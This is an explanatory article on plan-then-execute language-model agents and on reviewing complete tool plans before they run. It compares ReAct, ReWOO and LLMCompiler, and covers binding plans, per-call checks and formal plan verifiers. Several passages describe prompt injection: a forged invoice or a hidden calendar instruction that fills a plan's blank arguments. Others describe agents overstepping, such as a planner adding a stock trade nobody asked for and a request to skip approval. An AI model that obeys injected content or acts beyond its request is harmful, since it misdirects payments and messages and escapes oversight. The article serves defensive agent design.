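# Plan-then-execute agents and the review of complete tool plans before they run

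## Agents, tool calls and the points at which they can be reviewed

A language-model agent consists of a large language model, tools (such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system) and software that carries out the model's tool requests. Developers build agents for work that takes several steps, such as fixing a fault in a code base or filling in several web forms. Some agents use an interleaved loop, in which the model picks each step after reading the result of the previous one. Others use a plan-then-execute design, in which the model writes out all the steps before any of them run.

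A plan-then-execute agent produces a plan that a person or a program can inspect before the agent acts. The value of this review depends on what the plan shows, whether reviewers notice its faults, and whether the agent then follows it. It also depends on how much the agent's success rate drops because it plans before seeing any results.

### What a tool call is

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer describes each available tool to the model: its name, what it does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the tool's arguments and their types. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, uses a weather tool as its example. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model replies with a tool call, which gives the tool's name (get_weather) and its argument (Paris) in a structured text format called JSON. The developer's software reads the call, looks up the weather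 and gets back 25 degrees Celsius. It then sends the model the tool definition, the original question, the call and the result together, and the model either answers or requests another call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same arrangement for the company's Claude models: "The model never runs anything on its own." An agent's actions can be reviewed because ordinary software always handles the model's call before the tool runs. That software can pause, show the call to somebody, check it against a rule or refuse it.

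But whether a developer can review a tool call before it runs depends on whose software runs it. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the developer's application learns of them. In those cases, the developer can't hold the call for inspection and can only decide beforehand whether to enable the tool.

According to the OpenAI guide, a model can request several calls in one response, so a reviewer may see a batch of them at a single pause unless the developer switches that behaviour off. The guide also describes a "strict" setting that makes every call conform to its schema. For a payment tool, this would guarantee that the amount is a number, but not that it is the correct amount.

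### The interleaved loop

The standard form of the interleaved loop dates from 2022, when Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *ReAct* to combine written reasoning with acting in an environment, two abilities that earlier work had mostly studied separately. In a full round, the model first writes a thought, which is free text about what it has learned and what it needs next. It then writes an action, such as a search. The environment returns an observation, which is added to the text the model reads in the next round.

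In ReAct's notation, the model chooses the action *a*ₜ from the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the record of all observations and actions so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought is an action from *L* that changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It only adds to the context for the next choice. Because each action depends on the observations before it, no list of the actions exists before the run.

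One of the hand-written worked examples in the model's prompt shows the benefit of choosing each action after seeing the previous result. The question asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends. The model can search Wikipedia for a page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. It first searches for the orogeny and gets a passage that does not mention the eastern sector, so it looks up that phrase and finds that the sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name covers two different regions, so the model searches for the one in the United States, whose page gives a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet. A planner could have foreseen most of this sequence, but it could hardly have foreseen the ambiguous name that made the fourth call necessary.

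Yao and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-540B, a Google model. On ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, their best prompt succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 40% and 30.1%. Both versions chose their actions one at a time, so the comparison measures what thoughts add but doesn't show what an agent gains by waiting for results. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), however, found that neither interleaving thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts accounted for the gains. It attributed them to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test problems.

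The loop is still in use. Anthropic's current documentation describes it as a cycle that the developer's program repeats for as long as the model's responses contain tool calls, with no separate written thought required. Yao and colleagues confined their agent to Wikipedia and a mock shop, and they warned that a model connected to a wider environment might take harmful actions. Agents now come with tools that send real messages and change real records, so their actions can do more harm.

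### One task as a loop and as a plan

Suppose someone at a small firm tells an agent, "Pay this month's Acme invoice and send the receipt to our accountant." The agent can search the firm's mail, extract fields from a document, make bank payments and send email. In an interleaved loop, the run might go as follows.

1. The model requests a mail search for an Acme invoice from this month. The software runs the search and returns one message with a document attached.
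2. With that message now in its context, the model requests an extraction of the amount and the bank account. The tool returns 1,840 euros and an account number.
3. The model requests a payment of 1,840 euros to that account, and the payment tool returns a receipt.
4. The model requests an email to the accountant with the receipt attached. Once the mail tool confirms, the model writes a short closing message and the loop ends.

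If the search had returned two invoices, one of them headed "corrected", the model could have opened both or asked the user which to pay, and the rest of the run would have been different.

To write the same task down in advance, a planner has to deal with values it does not have yet. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with two calls: a first tool returns the user's location, San Francisco, and only then can the model fill in the location argument of the weather tool. Plan-first designs solve this with placeholders, named blanks that the software fills during the run with an earlier call's result. ReWOO and LLMCompiler, two well-known designs of this type, both use them. With placeholders, the Acme task becomes a tool plan of four calls:

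```
#1  search_mail("Acme invoice, this month")
#2  extract(from: #1, fields: amount, bank account)
#3  pay(amount: #2.amount, account: #2.account)
#4  send_email(to: the accountant's fixed address, attach: #3.receipt)

#1 --> #2 --> #3 --> #4
```

The last line is the plan's dependency graph. Each arrow means that the call on its right needs the result of the call on its left, and the arrows never lead back to an earlier call. Here the graph is a single chain. If the instruction had covered invoices from two suppliers, the graph would have had two branches, and the software could have run both at once. The system's planner writes the plan, and its executor runs the calls.

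A reader can tell from these lines, before anything runs, that the plan uses only four tools, in a fixed order, and makes one payment. The only email goes to the accountant, at an address that does not depend on anything the agent will read. No step deletes a message or forwards the mailbox to a stranger.

However, the amount and the payee are still blank. The reader knows that the agent will pay using whatever values call #2 extracts, and call #2 works on a message from outside the firm. The plan would look the same if someone had sent a forged Acme invoice.

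*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a plan with nearly the same structure. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, and the assistant plans two calls: read the calendar, then write an email with a blank body to a fixed address. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but they can change the body of the email in any way the attacker likes. The paper describes the protection as a form of control-flow integrity, meaning that a run can follow only the sequences of calls that trusted input laid down. This protection does not cover what goes into the blanks. The blank in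 the paper's example holds the text of a message to a known person, whereas the one in the Acme plan holds the account that receives the money.

### Binding and advisory plans

All of this assumes that the executor runs the plan as written. Some plans are binding, which means the executor cannot run a call that the plan does not contain. The plan-then-execute pattern of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues uses a binding plan, in the form of a fixed list of permitted calls. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to secure implementations, states the same principle in terms of timing. The agent writes its plan before it takes in any untrusted data, and the plan is then "held immutable" during execution.

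An advisory plan is a text, usually prose, that the agent receives with the task and can depart from. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a research prototype from Microsoft whose plans are lists of plain-language steps. A user can edit the list and has to accept it before work starts. The agents then choose the individual clicks and commands for each step as they go. The designers chose prose because people can read and edit it easily. *Magentic-UI* notes that a plan written as a Python program could express far more but would be harder for users to understand. However, a reviewer cannot tell from a prose step such as "pay the invoice" which calls the agent will make, or how many.

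The same plan can be binding in one system and advisory in another, depending on the executor. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built both versions for comparison in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* In the first, which they call "declared but unenforced", a model writes a plan and passes it to an ordinary ReAct loop, which has the plan in its context as advice but still chooses one action at a time. In the second, a router with no model in it passes the task to an executor built for the declared type of plan, and the executor's control flow keeps the steps in order. An enforced plan can still change during execution. One of their executors carries out a fixed plan to the end, while another revises the remaining steps after each result, which is known as replanning.

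A wider trend in the field is similar to binding plans but not identical. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent architectures (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), reports a practical shift from free-running loops such as ReAct towards explicit graphs with checkpoints and human approvals, in which developers specify the permitted transitions and the model makes the local decisions. A developer draws such a graph once for a whole class of tasks, whereas a plan-then-execute agent produces a new plan for each request, which someone may need to review.

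In the Acme task, if the firm's owner approves the four calls and the plan is binding, the agent cannot make a second payment, whatever text the invoice contains. If the plan is advisory, the model can still call the payment tool at any point in the run, so the owner has approved only what the agent intends to do.

### Before the run, before each call, after the run

Upfront plan review happens after the plan is complete and before its first call runs. *Osprey* (2025) describes an agent framework for the control systems of particle accelerators. The framework generates the full execution plan before it calls any tool, then stops so that operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes in the machine. The reviewer can also be a program. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* describes a design that checks each plan against fixed security policies, such as rules on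 where information may flow, before execution begins. In the Acme case, a program could easily confirm that the plan contains a single payment and that its email goes to an address on the firm's list. An interleaved loop can't be reviewed this way because it has no complete plan before it starts making calls.

A per-call check comes later and covers one call at a time. The software pauses just before a call runs, once its arguments have been filled in, so the reviewer sees the actual values, such as a payment of 1,840 euros and the recipient's account number. A person could compare the account number with the one on last month's invoice, and a program could check it against a register of suppliers. Both kinds of agent allow this check if the developer's own software runs the tool. In Magentic-UI, the check is a request for the user's approval before high-stakes actions. In an interleaved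 loop, the reviewer of a single call cannot see what the agent will do next, because the model has not chosen it yet.

People can also intervene during a run without approving or rejecting a particular call. Yao and colleagues describe an agent that was failing at a household game because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. A person deleted the statement and added hints to a later thought, and the agent completed the task. They present this as a single demonstration and leave systematic study to others.

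After the run, the reviewer has the whole record, including every argument and result. Magentic-UI users can go back through the actions under each step of the plan or ask the agent follow-up questions, and a question that calls for new actions starts a new round of planning. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm, all new to Magentic-UI, checked its work using the plan summary, a trace that described each action and linked it to a screenshot, and the final answer. Some of them changed the plan only after seeing the answer. Reviewing after the run works well enough for a question about the web, because the user can have the agent try again. But by the time anyone reads the record of the Acme run, the accountant has the receipt, and if the account number was wrong, the firm has to ask its bank to recover the money.

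## How ReWOO and LLMCompiler write a plan before running it

ReWOO and LLMCompiler, both from 2023, were designed to make agents cheaper and faster. They also produce a plan that somebody could review, but only as a by-product. They differ in how much of a run the plan covers and in whether the planner finishes writing it before the first tool call runs.

### The three parts of ReWOO

In an interleaved loop, the software resends the whole record of the run to the model after every tool call. Xu, Peng and colleagues released *ReWOO*, short for "reasoning without observation", in May 2023 to remove this repetition. It divides the agent into a Planner, a Worker and a Solver.

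The Planner is a language model that receives the task, a description of the tools and a few worked examples. It writes the whole plan in a single response. Each step states its purpose in one sentence and then gives a tool call. Numbered placeholders stand for the steps' results, with #E1 for the first, #E2 for the second and so on (the E is for "evidence").

The Worker runs the calls and fills in the placeholders. When all the calls have finished, the Solver writes the answer from the task, the plan and the results. The Solver is a second use of the language model, and its prompt includes an instruction to treat the results with caution because long ones may contain irrelevant material.

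One of the paper's examples asks who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Raymond Polito. In shortened form, the plan is:

```
#E1 = Wikipedia[Jon Raymond Polito]
#E2 = LLM[name of the 1989 comic book, given #E1]
#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2 film version]
#E4 = LLM[who made #E2, given #E3]
```

The first call fetched Polito's page, which lists several of his films. The second went to a separate language model, which picked out *The Rocketeer*. The third fetched the page about that film, the fourth extracted the name Dave Stevens, and the Solver gave it as the answer. ReAct needed only two searches for the same question, because its model read Polito's page and chose the film in its next thought. ReWOO's Planner never reads a result, so it has to plan a call to another model for any judgement that depends on one.

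The plan is binding because no part of ReWOO can add a fifth call. As in the Acme plan, a reviewer would find blanks in it, because the third call's search query will be a model's reply to the second call.

ReWOO also cannot replan, so the Worker continues after a call fails. Another of the paper's questions asks which artist featured on a number one single by the singer Melanie C and later died in a car accident. The first search found no page under the singer's name and returned a list of similar titles. The next call, to a language model, still produced the right artist, Lisa Lopes, presumably from training, since her name was not in the search result. This does no harm in a trivia question, but in the Acme task a planned payment would also go ahead after a failed extraction, unless the software checked the values or the payment tool rejected them.

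### Why planning first uses fewer tokens

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word. Xu and colleagues compare how many input tokens the loop and ReWOO send to the model. In the formulas below, *C*, *S* and *Q* are the numbers of tokens in the instructions, the worked examples and the question. In a loop of *k* steps, step *j* adds a thought, an action and an observation, with lengths *T*, *A* and *O* in tokens. In ReWOO, step *j* adds a piece of plan and a piece of evidence, with lengths *P* and *E*.

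```
Loop:   k(C + S + Q)  +  sum for j = 1 to k-1 of (k - j)(T_j + A_j + O_j)

ReWOO:  (C_planner + S + Q)  +  (C_solver + Q)  +  sum for j = 1 to k of (P_j + E_j)
```

Over *k* steps, the loop sends the fixed text *k* times. It also resends the text of step *j* in each of the *k* − *j* model calls that follow, so the total text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. ReWOO sends the examples once, to the Planner, and the text of each step once, to the Solver.

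Suppose a task has five steps, with a fixed prompt of 1,000 tokens and 200 tokens of text for each step. The loop sends the fixed prompt five times, for 5,000 tokens. It also sends the first step's text four times, the second's three times, the third's twice and the fourth's once. These ten repeats add 2,000 tokens, for a total of 7,000. ReWOO sends 1,000 tokens to the Planner and 1,200 to the Solver (200 of prompt and question, and 1,000 of plan and evidence), for a total of 2,200. With ten steps, the totals would be 19,000 tokens for the loop and 3,200 for ReWOO.

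Providers have since introduced prompt caching, which stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt and lowers the charge when a later prompt begins with the same text. An interleaved loop benefits from this because each of its prompts extends the one before. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that rate, the five-step loop would cost as much as about 2,320 full-price tokens, against 2,200 for ReWOO. This calculation leaves out charges for writing to the cache and the minimum length for caching. That minimum is 1,024 tokens or more on these models, so the 1,000-token opening would not qualify by itself. In the paper's tests on web research with 10,000-token instructions, caching cut the cost of agent sessions by 41% to 80%.

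ReAct still uses far more tokens than direct planning, even if tokens have become cheaper. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) measured 1,400 to 1,600 tokens per episode for models that planned directly, and 15,500 to 40,200 for ReAct.

### ReWOO's results on GPT-3.5

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. ReWOO answered 42.4% of them correctly and ReAct 40.8%. ReWOO used an average of 1,986 tokens per question, compared with 9,795 for ReAct.

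Much of ReWOO's saving on HotpotQA came from the worked examples. The prompts contained six, and ReAct's versions included long Wikipedia passages, which the software resent at every step. On StrategyQA, where the prompts had one example, ReWOO averaged 1,287 tokens and ReAct 1,686, a saving of only 24%.

The paper's text reports an "absolute" accuracy gain of 4.4% across six public benchmarks, but the scores in its results table give a mean gain of about 2.6 percentage points. That is about 4.5% of ReAct's average score, so the text probably presents a relative gain as an absolute one. It seems to do the same for a set of questions on the 2023 State of the Union address, where it gives an absolute gain of 8% although the scores, 70.2% and 64.8%, are 5.4 points apart.

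The gains are also small given the number of questions. The physics benchmark had 53, so ReWOO's lead of 1.9 points on it amounts to one question. On three of the six benchmarks, the same model scored higher without tools than either agent did with them. These scores support the claim that GPT-3.5 lost no accuracy on short question-answering tasks when it planned before seeing tool results. They are weak evidence about agents that change records or send messages.

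The paper's robustness test has a similar limit. Xu and colleagues made every tool reply that it had found no evidence. ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 40.8 points, to zero, while ReWOO's fell by 29.2 points, to 13.2%. A higher score in this test means that the system answered correctly more often even though all its tools had failed. That helps with quiz questions, but an agent that pays invoices ought to stop when its tools fail. Even on HotpotQA, the model did much better with no tools at all, answering 37.8% of the questions correctly.

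Xu and colleagues labelled the causes of 100 ReWOO failures and 100 ReAct failures on HotpotQA to find out why ReWOO did slightly better. A failure could have more than one label.

| Cause of failure | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning misled or left the question | 76 | 51 |
| Search returned nothing relevant | 20 | 29 |
| Run exceeded the model's token limit | 18 | 0 |
| Steps and results were right, final answer wrong | 3 | 11 |
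| Question ambiguous, or reference answer wrong or outdated | 17 | 17 |

ReAct often alternated between two failing tools until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. ReWOO cannot loop this way because the number of calls is fixed from the start. Its failures more often came from a search that did not return what a later step needed. In one case, the Planner wrote a Wikipedia search for a person, followed by a call to a model to extract the person's age from the result. The plan looked reasonable, but it could work only if the search result gave the age. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such planning becomes impractical when the planner has little information about its surroundings, as in a household game where an object could be in any of several places.

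Some of ReWOO's faults are visible in the plan, so a reviewer could catch them before the run. Its accuracy on HotpotQA tended to fall when it had more tools. The researchers examined 20 questions that it had answered with two tools but failed with seven. In 17 of them, it had misused a tool, for instance by looking up a celebrity on Yelp, a business-review site.

Two of the paper's demonstrations show what a reviewer could and could not have caught by reading the plan. In the first, a user asks whether there is a stock worth buying today. The Planner writes four calls, and the last one places a trade, although the user only asked for advice. A reviewer could have removed that call. In the second, a user wants to email the computer scientist Yann LeCun about a teaching job. The plan searches for his address and then sends the email to #E3, the placeholder for the search result. The search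 returned "@lecun.org. @fb.com. @courant.nyu.edu.", which contains no usable address, but the mail tool reported that it had sent the message. A reviewer could have seen that the message was signed "[Name]", but only a per-call check would have shown the faulty recipient, because it did not exist until the search had run.

Because the Planner never handles tool results, developers can also train it separately. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2,000 plans that had led to correct answers. As the Planner, it matched GPT-3.5 on three benchmarks, though they describe GPT-3.5 as 25 times larger. A system can therefore use one model to write the plan and another to interpret the results.

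### How LLMCompiler runs calls in parallel

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMCompiler, which first appeared in December 2023. When a compiler translates a program into machine instructions, it can find instructions that do not depend on each other and arrange for them to run at the same time. LLMCompiler does the same with tool calls. ReWOO's placeholders already record which calls depend on which, but ReWOO does not use this information to save time.

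In the LLMCompiler paper's main example, the question is how much Microsoft's market value would have to grow to exceed Apple's. The planner, a language model, writes three numbered tasks. Task 1 searches for Microsoft's value, task 2 searches for Apple's, and task 3 is a calculation whose arguments contain the placeholders $1 and $2. Task 3 depends on the results of tasks 1 and 2, which don't depend on each other.

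A component called the task fetching unit reads this list and releases each task as soon as the results it needs are available, replacing the placeholders with those results. The unit is simple queuing software and doesn't use a language model. The executor then runs the released tasks at once, each with its own tool. In the example, both searches run together and the calculation follows. At the end, a model reads the results and either answers the user or triggers a new plan.

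At about the same time, OpenAI released a feature that lets a model request several calls in one response, but only calls that are ready to run immediately. A task might need a set of searches followed by two stages of calculation, each using the results of the stage before. With OpenAI's feature, the model would need three responses to request all of these calls, and a reviewer of the first response would see only the searches. LLMCompiler's planner writes all three stages in one response.

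Some features of LLMCompiler make its plans harder to review. ReWOO's Planner explains each call in a sentence, but the instructions to LLMCompiler's planner forbid explanatory comments, so the reader sees only numbered calls. A tool can also be a language-model agent, so one line of the plan may stand for many actions that the plan doesn't list.

Kim and colleagues give a simple model of the time saved. Suppose a task needs *N* independent calls, that the model takes time *p*ᵢ to write call *i*, and that the tool takes time *e*ᵢ to run it. Then:

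```
ReAct:        T = sum of (p_i + e_i)
LLMCompiler:  T = sum of p_i  +  the largest e_i
```

The speed-up approaches *N* when the tools are slow and planning is quick, but there is hardly any when planning takes most of the time. On the Movie Recommendation benchmark, which needs eight independent searches, LLMCompiler was 3.74 times as fast as ReAct. Planning took an average of 1.88 seconds and the final answer 1.62, together more than half of the 5.47-second total. The final step also had to wait for the slowest search, which took 1.13 seconds on average, nearly twice the mean for all searches.

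### Streaming

In the design described so far, the executor waits for the planner to finish. LLMCompiler can also stream the plan. The planner then passes on each task as soon as it has written it, and the task starts once its inputs are ready, so the first calls run while the model is still writing the later ones.

With streaming, a reviewer can't read the whole plan before the agent starts running it. If the Acme instruction covered two suppliers, a streaming agent could pay the first before the planner had written the payment to the second. A reviewer checking that the total stayed within budget would then see the complete plan too late to stop the first payment.

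A developer can switch streaming off, but LLMCompiler then takes longer. In the paper's tests, the average time rose from 3.95 to 4.00 seconds on HotpotQA and from 5.47 to 5.64 seconds on Movie Recommendation. It rose more, from 16.69 to 21.72 seconds, on ParallelQA, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues wrote themselves. The calculation tool there was slow, so streaming had let much of the planning happen while the tool ran. Even without streaming, LLMCompiler was much faster on ParallelQA than ReAct, which took 35.90 seconds. In all three tests, the added delay was short compared with the time a person would need to read a plan.

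### Replanning

LLMCompiler's planner can stop before its plan is complete. It ends a plan with a special closing call, defined in its instructions, either when the plan is sufficient to answer the user or when it cannot continue without results. In the second case, the executor runs the tasks planned so far and returns the results to the planner, which writes a new set of tasks. Kim and colleagues note that a developer could build simple if-then branches into a fixed graph. They intend replanning for cases with too many possible outcomes to list.

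The LLMCompiler paper uses the Game of 24 as a test, in which a player must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 2, 4, 4 and 7 can be combined as 4 × (7 − 4) × 2. In an earlier method, Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes partial solutions and judges how promising each one is, and the best are carried into the next round. LLMCompiler uses the same procedure but runs the proposals and judgements in parallel.

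LLMCompiler cannot solve the Game of 24 with one static graph, because the calls in each round take the previous round's candidates as arguments. In Kim and colleagues' example for the planner, the first plan has four calls. The next has twelve, including a proposal and a judgement for each of the five surviving candidates. A reviewer who approved the first plan could not have seen those twelve calls. On 100 games with GPT-4, LLMCompiler succeeded 75.33% of the time and took 83.6 seconds, while Tree of Thoughts succeeded 74.00% of the time and took 241.2 seconds.

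LLMCompiler can also use replanning for questions that ReWOO would handle with placeholders. One HotpotQA question asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. LLMCompiler first searches for the actress, then replans and searches for her position. A ReWOO plan would contain both searches from the start, with a placeholder for her name, so its reviewer would see the whole sequence but not the name. A reviewer of LLMCompiler's second plan would see the name, but only after the first plan has run.

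### LLMCompiler's results

The table below gives accuracy, average time and cost per 1,000 questions for the tests on OpenAI's models. Each HotpotQA question compared two entities, so it needed two independent searches. On HotpotQA and Movie Recommendation, ReAct's accuracy and time come from an improved prompt, which Kim and colleagues wrote to stop ReAct from repeating searches or finishing too soon.

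| Benchmark | ReAct | OpenAI parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (comparisons) | 62.47%, 7.12 s, $5.00 | 62.05%, 4.42 s, $2.66 | 62.00%, 3.95 s, $1.47 |
| Movie Recommendation | 72.47%, 20.47 s, $20.46 | 77.00%, 7.42 s, $6.14 | 77.13%, 5.47 s, $3.04 |
| ParallelQA | 89.09%, 35.90 s, $480 | 87.32%, 19.29 s, $260 | 89.38%, 16.69 s, $103 |

LLMCompiler clearly saved time and money compared with ReAct, but their accuracy was nearly equal on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, Movie Recommendation, ReAct lost points because it often answered before looking up all eight films. With the original prompt, it stopped early in about 85% of cases. OpenAI's parallel calls did almost as well as LLMCompiler, so the improvement seems to come from requesting all the searches together, which doesn't require a complete plan.

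LLMCompiler had a larger advantage with LLaMA-2 70B, an open model from Meta, scoring 68.14% on ParallelQA against 59.59% for ReAct. ReAct made repeated calls in about a fifth of the cases. On HotpotQA, however, ReAct could retry a failed search under a different name, which sometimes led to a correct answer that LLMCompiler missed. Kim and colleagues reported that this happened in under 3% of cases.

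That figure depends on how often searches fail, and the researchers designed ParallelQA to make failures rare. Its 113 questions involve facts and arithmetic, such as which of two merged pairs of US states would have the higher population density. The researchers chose questions that an agent could answer from the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article because they wanted to test whether the planner could break a question into parts. This removes the surprises that break plans, so the benchmark is weak evidence about planning in a mailbox or a code base, where the agent often doesn't know what it will find.

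Kim and colleagues also traced the causes of LLMCompiler's 36 failures on ParallelQA. Planning errors, such as passing the wrong task's result to a later call, caused three of them (8%). The executor caused 64%, through faults such as wrong unit conversions in the calculation tool, and the final answering step caused the other 28%. Even a perfect reviewer of the plans could have prevented only the three planning failures. By contrast, 51 of 100 ReWOO failures on HotpotQA involved bad reasoning, and more of those faults may have been visible in the plan.

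On WebShop, the simulated shop Yao and colleagues had used for ReAct, LLMCompiler with GPT-4 bought a suitable item in 55.6% of tasks, against 35.2% for ReAct. It was slower, at 26.73 seconds against 19.90, mainly because of the time spent planning. LLMCompiler also had a tool that opened every item in the search results, usually ten, whereas ReAct tended to choose an item after seeing too few. This wider search may explain more of the improvement than the advance plan does. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result from a later test in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*. On a small open model, an adapted LLMCompiler scored 7.2 to 16.7 points below a plain tool-calling loop on three of four benchmarks, while an adapted ReWOO stayed within 2.7 points of the loop on all four.

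### When there is a complete plan to review

Later versions of LLMCompiler keep its cycle of planning and replanning. LangChain, a developer of agent software, publishes a version in which the planner receives its previous plan when it has to write a new one. *FAME* (2026) presents a platform for running agent workflows on cloud services, and its version allows up to three new plans per task. It also adds a repair step. If a planned call fails, or its arguments do not match what the tool expects, a small agent changes the arguments and tries again. The call that runs may then differ from the one in the plan, even if a reviewer approved that plan.

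*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for designs that replan. Each version of the plan stays fixed while it is in use, and a set procedure limits when the system may replace it. A reviewer could then approve one version at a time. The paper found the ordinary agent loop in 42 of the 70 open-source projects it examined, so such designs are in the minority.

Neither ReWOO nor LLMCompiler pauses for approval, so a developer who wants to review a plan before it runs has to add the pause. The table below shows where a complete plan exists before any of its calls has run. Its contents are inferred from the designs and were not tested in either paper.

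| Design | Is there a complete plan before any of its calls run? | What a reviewer could read at that point |
|---|---|---|
| ReWOO | Always | Every call of the run, with placeholders still blank |
| LLMCompiler with replanning, streaming off | Once per round | The calls of that round only |
| LLMCompiler with streaming | Not guaranteed, because early calls can run while the planner is writing later ones | Possibly only part of the plan |
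| ReAct | Never | The next call only |

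## The case for reviewing the whole plan first

A reviewer with the complete tool plan can see how the calls fit together, which nobody can see from one call at a time, and can do so before the agent has done anything irreversible. If the plan is binding and the planner wrote it before the agent read any outside content, an attacker who controls that content can't add calls to the plan.

### Faults that lie between calls

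Suppose an agent plans to tidy a firm's records by deleting last year's invoices. The deletion call names the right folder and year, so it looks correct by itself, but the plan is faulty because no earlier call makes a backup. The table below lists similar faults and what a per-call check would need to catch them.

| Fault | Example | Could a per-call check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private data reaches an outsider | An email to the accountant includes the results of a whole mail search | Only if the software tracks where each value came from |
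| Missing safeguard | The agent deletes files without a backup | Yes, at the deletion, if it keeps a log of earlier calls |
| Wrong order | The agent disconnects a computer before confirming that it is the infected one | Yes, with a log |
| Duplicated action | Two calls pay the same invoice | Yes, with a log, but only after the first payment |
| Unneeded tool | The agent places a trade when the user asked for advice | Only if the check takes the user's request into account |
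| Missing follow-up | The agent opens an incident ticket and never closes it | Not until the run ends |

With a good log, a per-call check can find several of these faults, but it can't find the last one in time because the fault is a missing call. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks plans formally and then monitors the run. One of its test rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing to it. A per-call guard used for comparison could block a write with no read before it, but could not ensure that a read came afterwards.

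Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, tested a checker on faults of this type. Their system extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence that checks calls as they run. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeLoT converts the program into a model with a finite number of states, roughly one for each point in the program. A model checker, which examines every possible path through such a model, then tests it against rules written in temporal logic. One rule is:

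```
AG( create_ticket  =>  AF( resolve_incident  or  escalate ) )
```

AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". The rule therefore requires that whenever the agent opens a ticket, it later resolves or escalates the incident. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, which the planner can use to correct the plan.

For the test, the researchers wrote a safe plan of eight calls for handling a security alert, and seven faulty versions of it. In one version the agent isolated a computer without human approval, and in another it never closed the ticket. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one in which the agent passed an untrusted network address to a blocking tool. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL's per-call policies can't naturally express, and their simplified version tracked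 only untrusted data. The test therefore shows that these faults can be detected in a plan, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans itself from requests designed to produce bad ones. One request told the agent to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT caught the bad plan in all four cases.

### Stopping before an irreversible call

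The computer scientist Erik Meijer argues for formal checks because agents now have tools with potentially irreversible effects. His *Guardians of the Agents* mentions both malicious people and models that exploit loopholes. Meijer (2026) goes further in the conference talk *Return of the Theorem*, where he proposes treating agents as "guilty until proven innocent" and permitting no action until software has verified it as safe. In his design, logic solvers check each plan against a business's formal rules, so developers don't have to trust the model that wrote the plan.

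A per-call check can also stop an irreversible call, since it runs just before the call does. But by then the agent may have made other changes. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her to another flight. The agent cancels her booking, and the check then refuses the new one because it breaks a fare rule. She now has no flight, even though each decision was correct on its own. A reviewer with the whole plan could have seen that the new booking broke the rule before the agent cancelled the old one.

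SOTERIA includes a test for this kind of dead end. Its plans contain branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". Before the run, a verifier checks that at least one branch can be taken at every step, whatever values the tools return. It also checks that every call meets its tool's stated requirements and that every path obeys the company's policies. In one example from the paper, a cancellation plan checks the age of the booking but not whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The verifier rejects this plan before the agent looks up the reservation.

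Early rejection also saves work. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a security alert at length and then needs approval to isolate a computer. If the plan has no approval step, a per-call check stops the agent only after it has finished the whole investigation.

### Following private data through a plan

A short program can find the first fault in the table. In the faulty version of the invoice plan below, the planner has attached the results of the whole mail search to the accountant's email.

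```
#1  search_mail("Acme invoice, this month")
#2  extract(from: #1, fields: amount, bank account)
#3  pay(amount: #2.amount, account: #2.account)
#4  send_email(to: the accountant's fixed address, attach: #1, #3.receipt)

#1 --> #2 --> #3 --> #4
#1 ----------------> #4
```

The check has four steps.

1. Somebody at the firm labels the tools in advance. The mail search is a source, because it returns private data. The payment and email tools are outlets, because they send data outside the firm. The extraction tool is a release, because it returns only an amount and an account number, which the firm allows to leave.
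2. The program reads the plan and lists its arrows.
3. Starting from each source, the program follows the arrows and marks every call that private data reaches. It doesn't go past a release.
4. If it has marked an outlet, it rejects the plan and reports the path.

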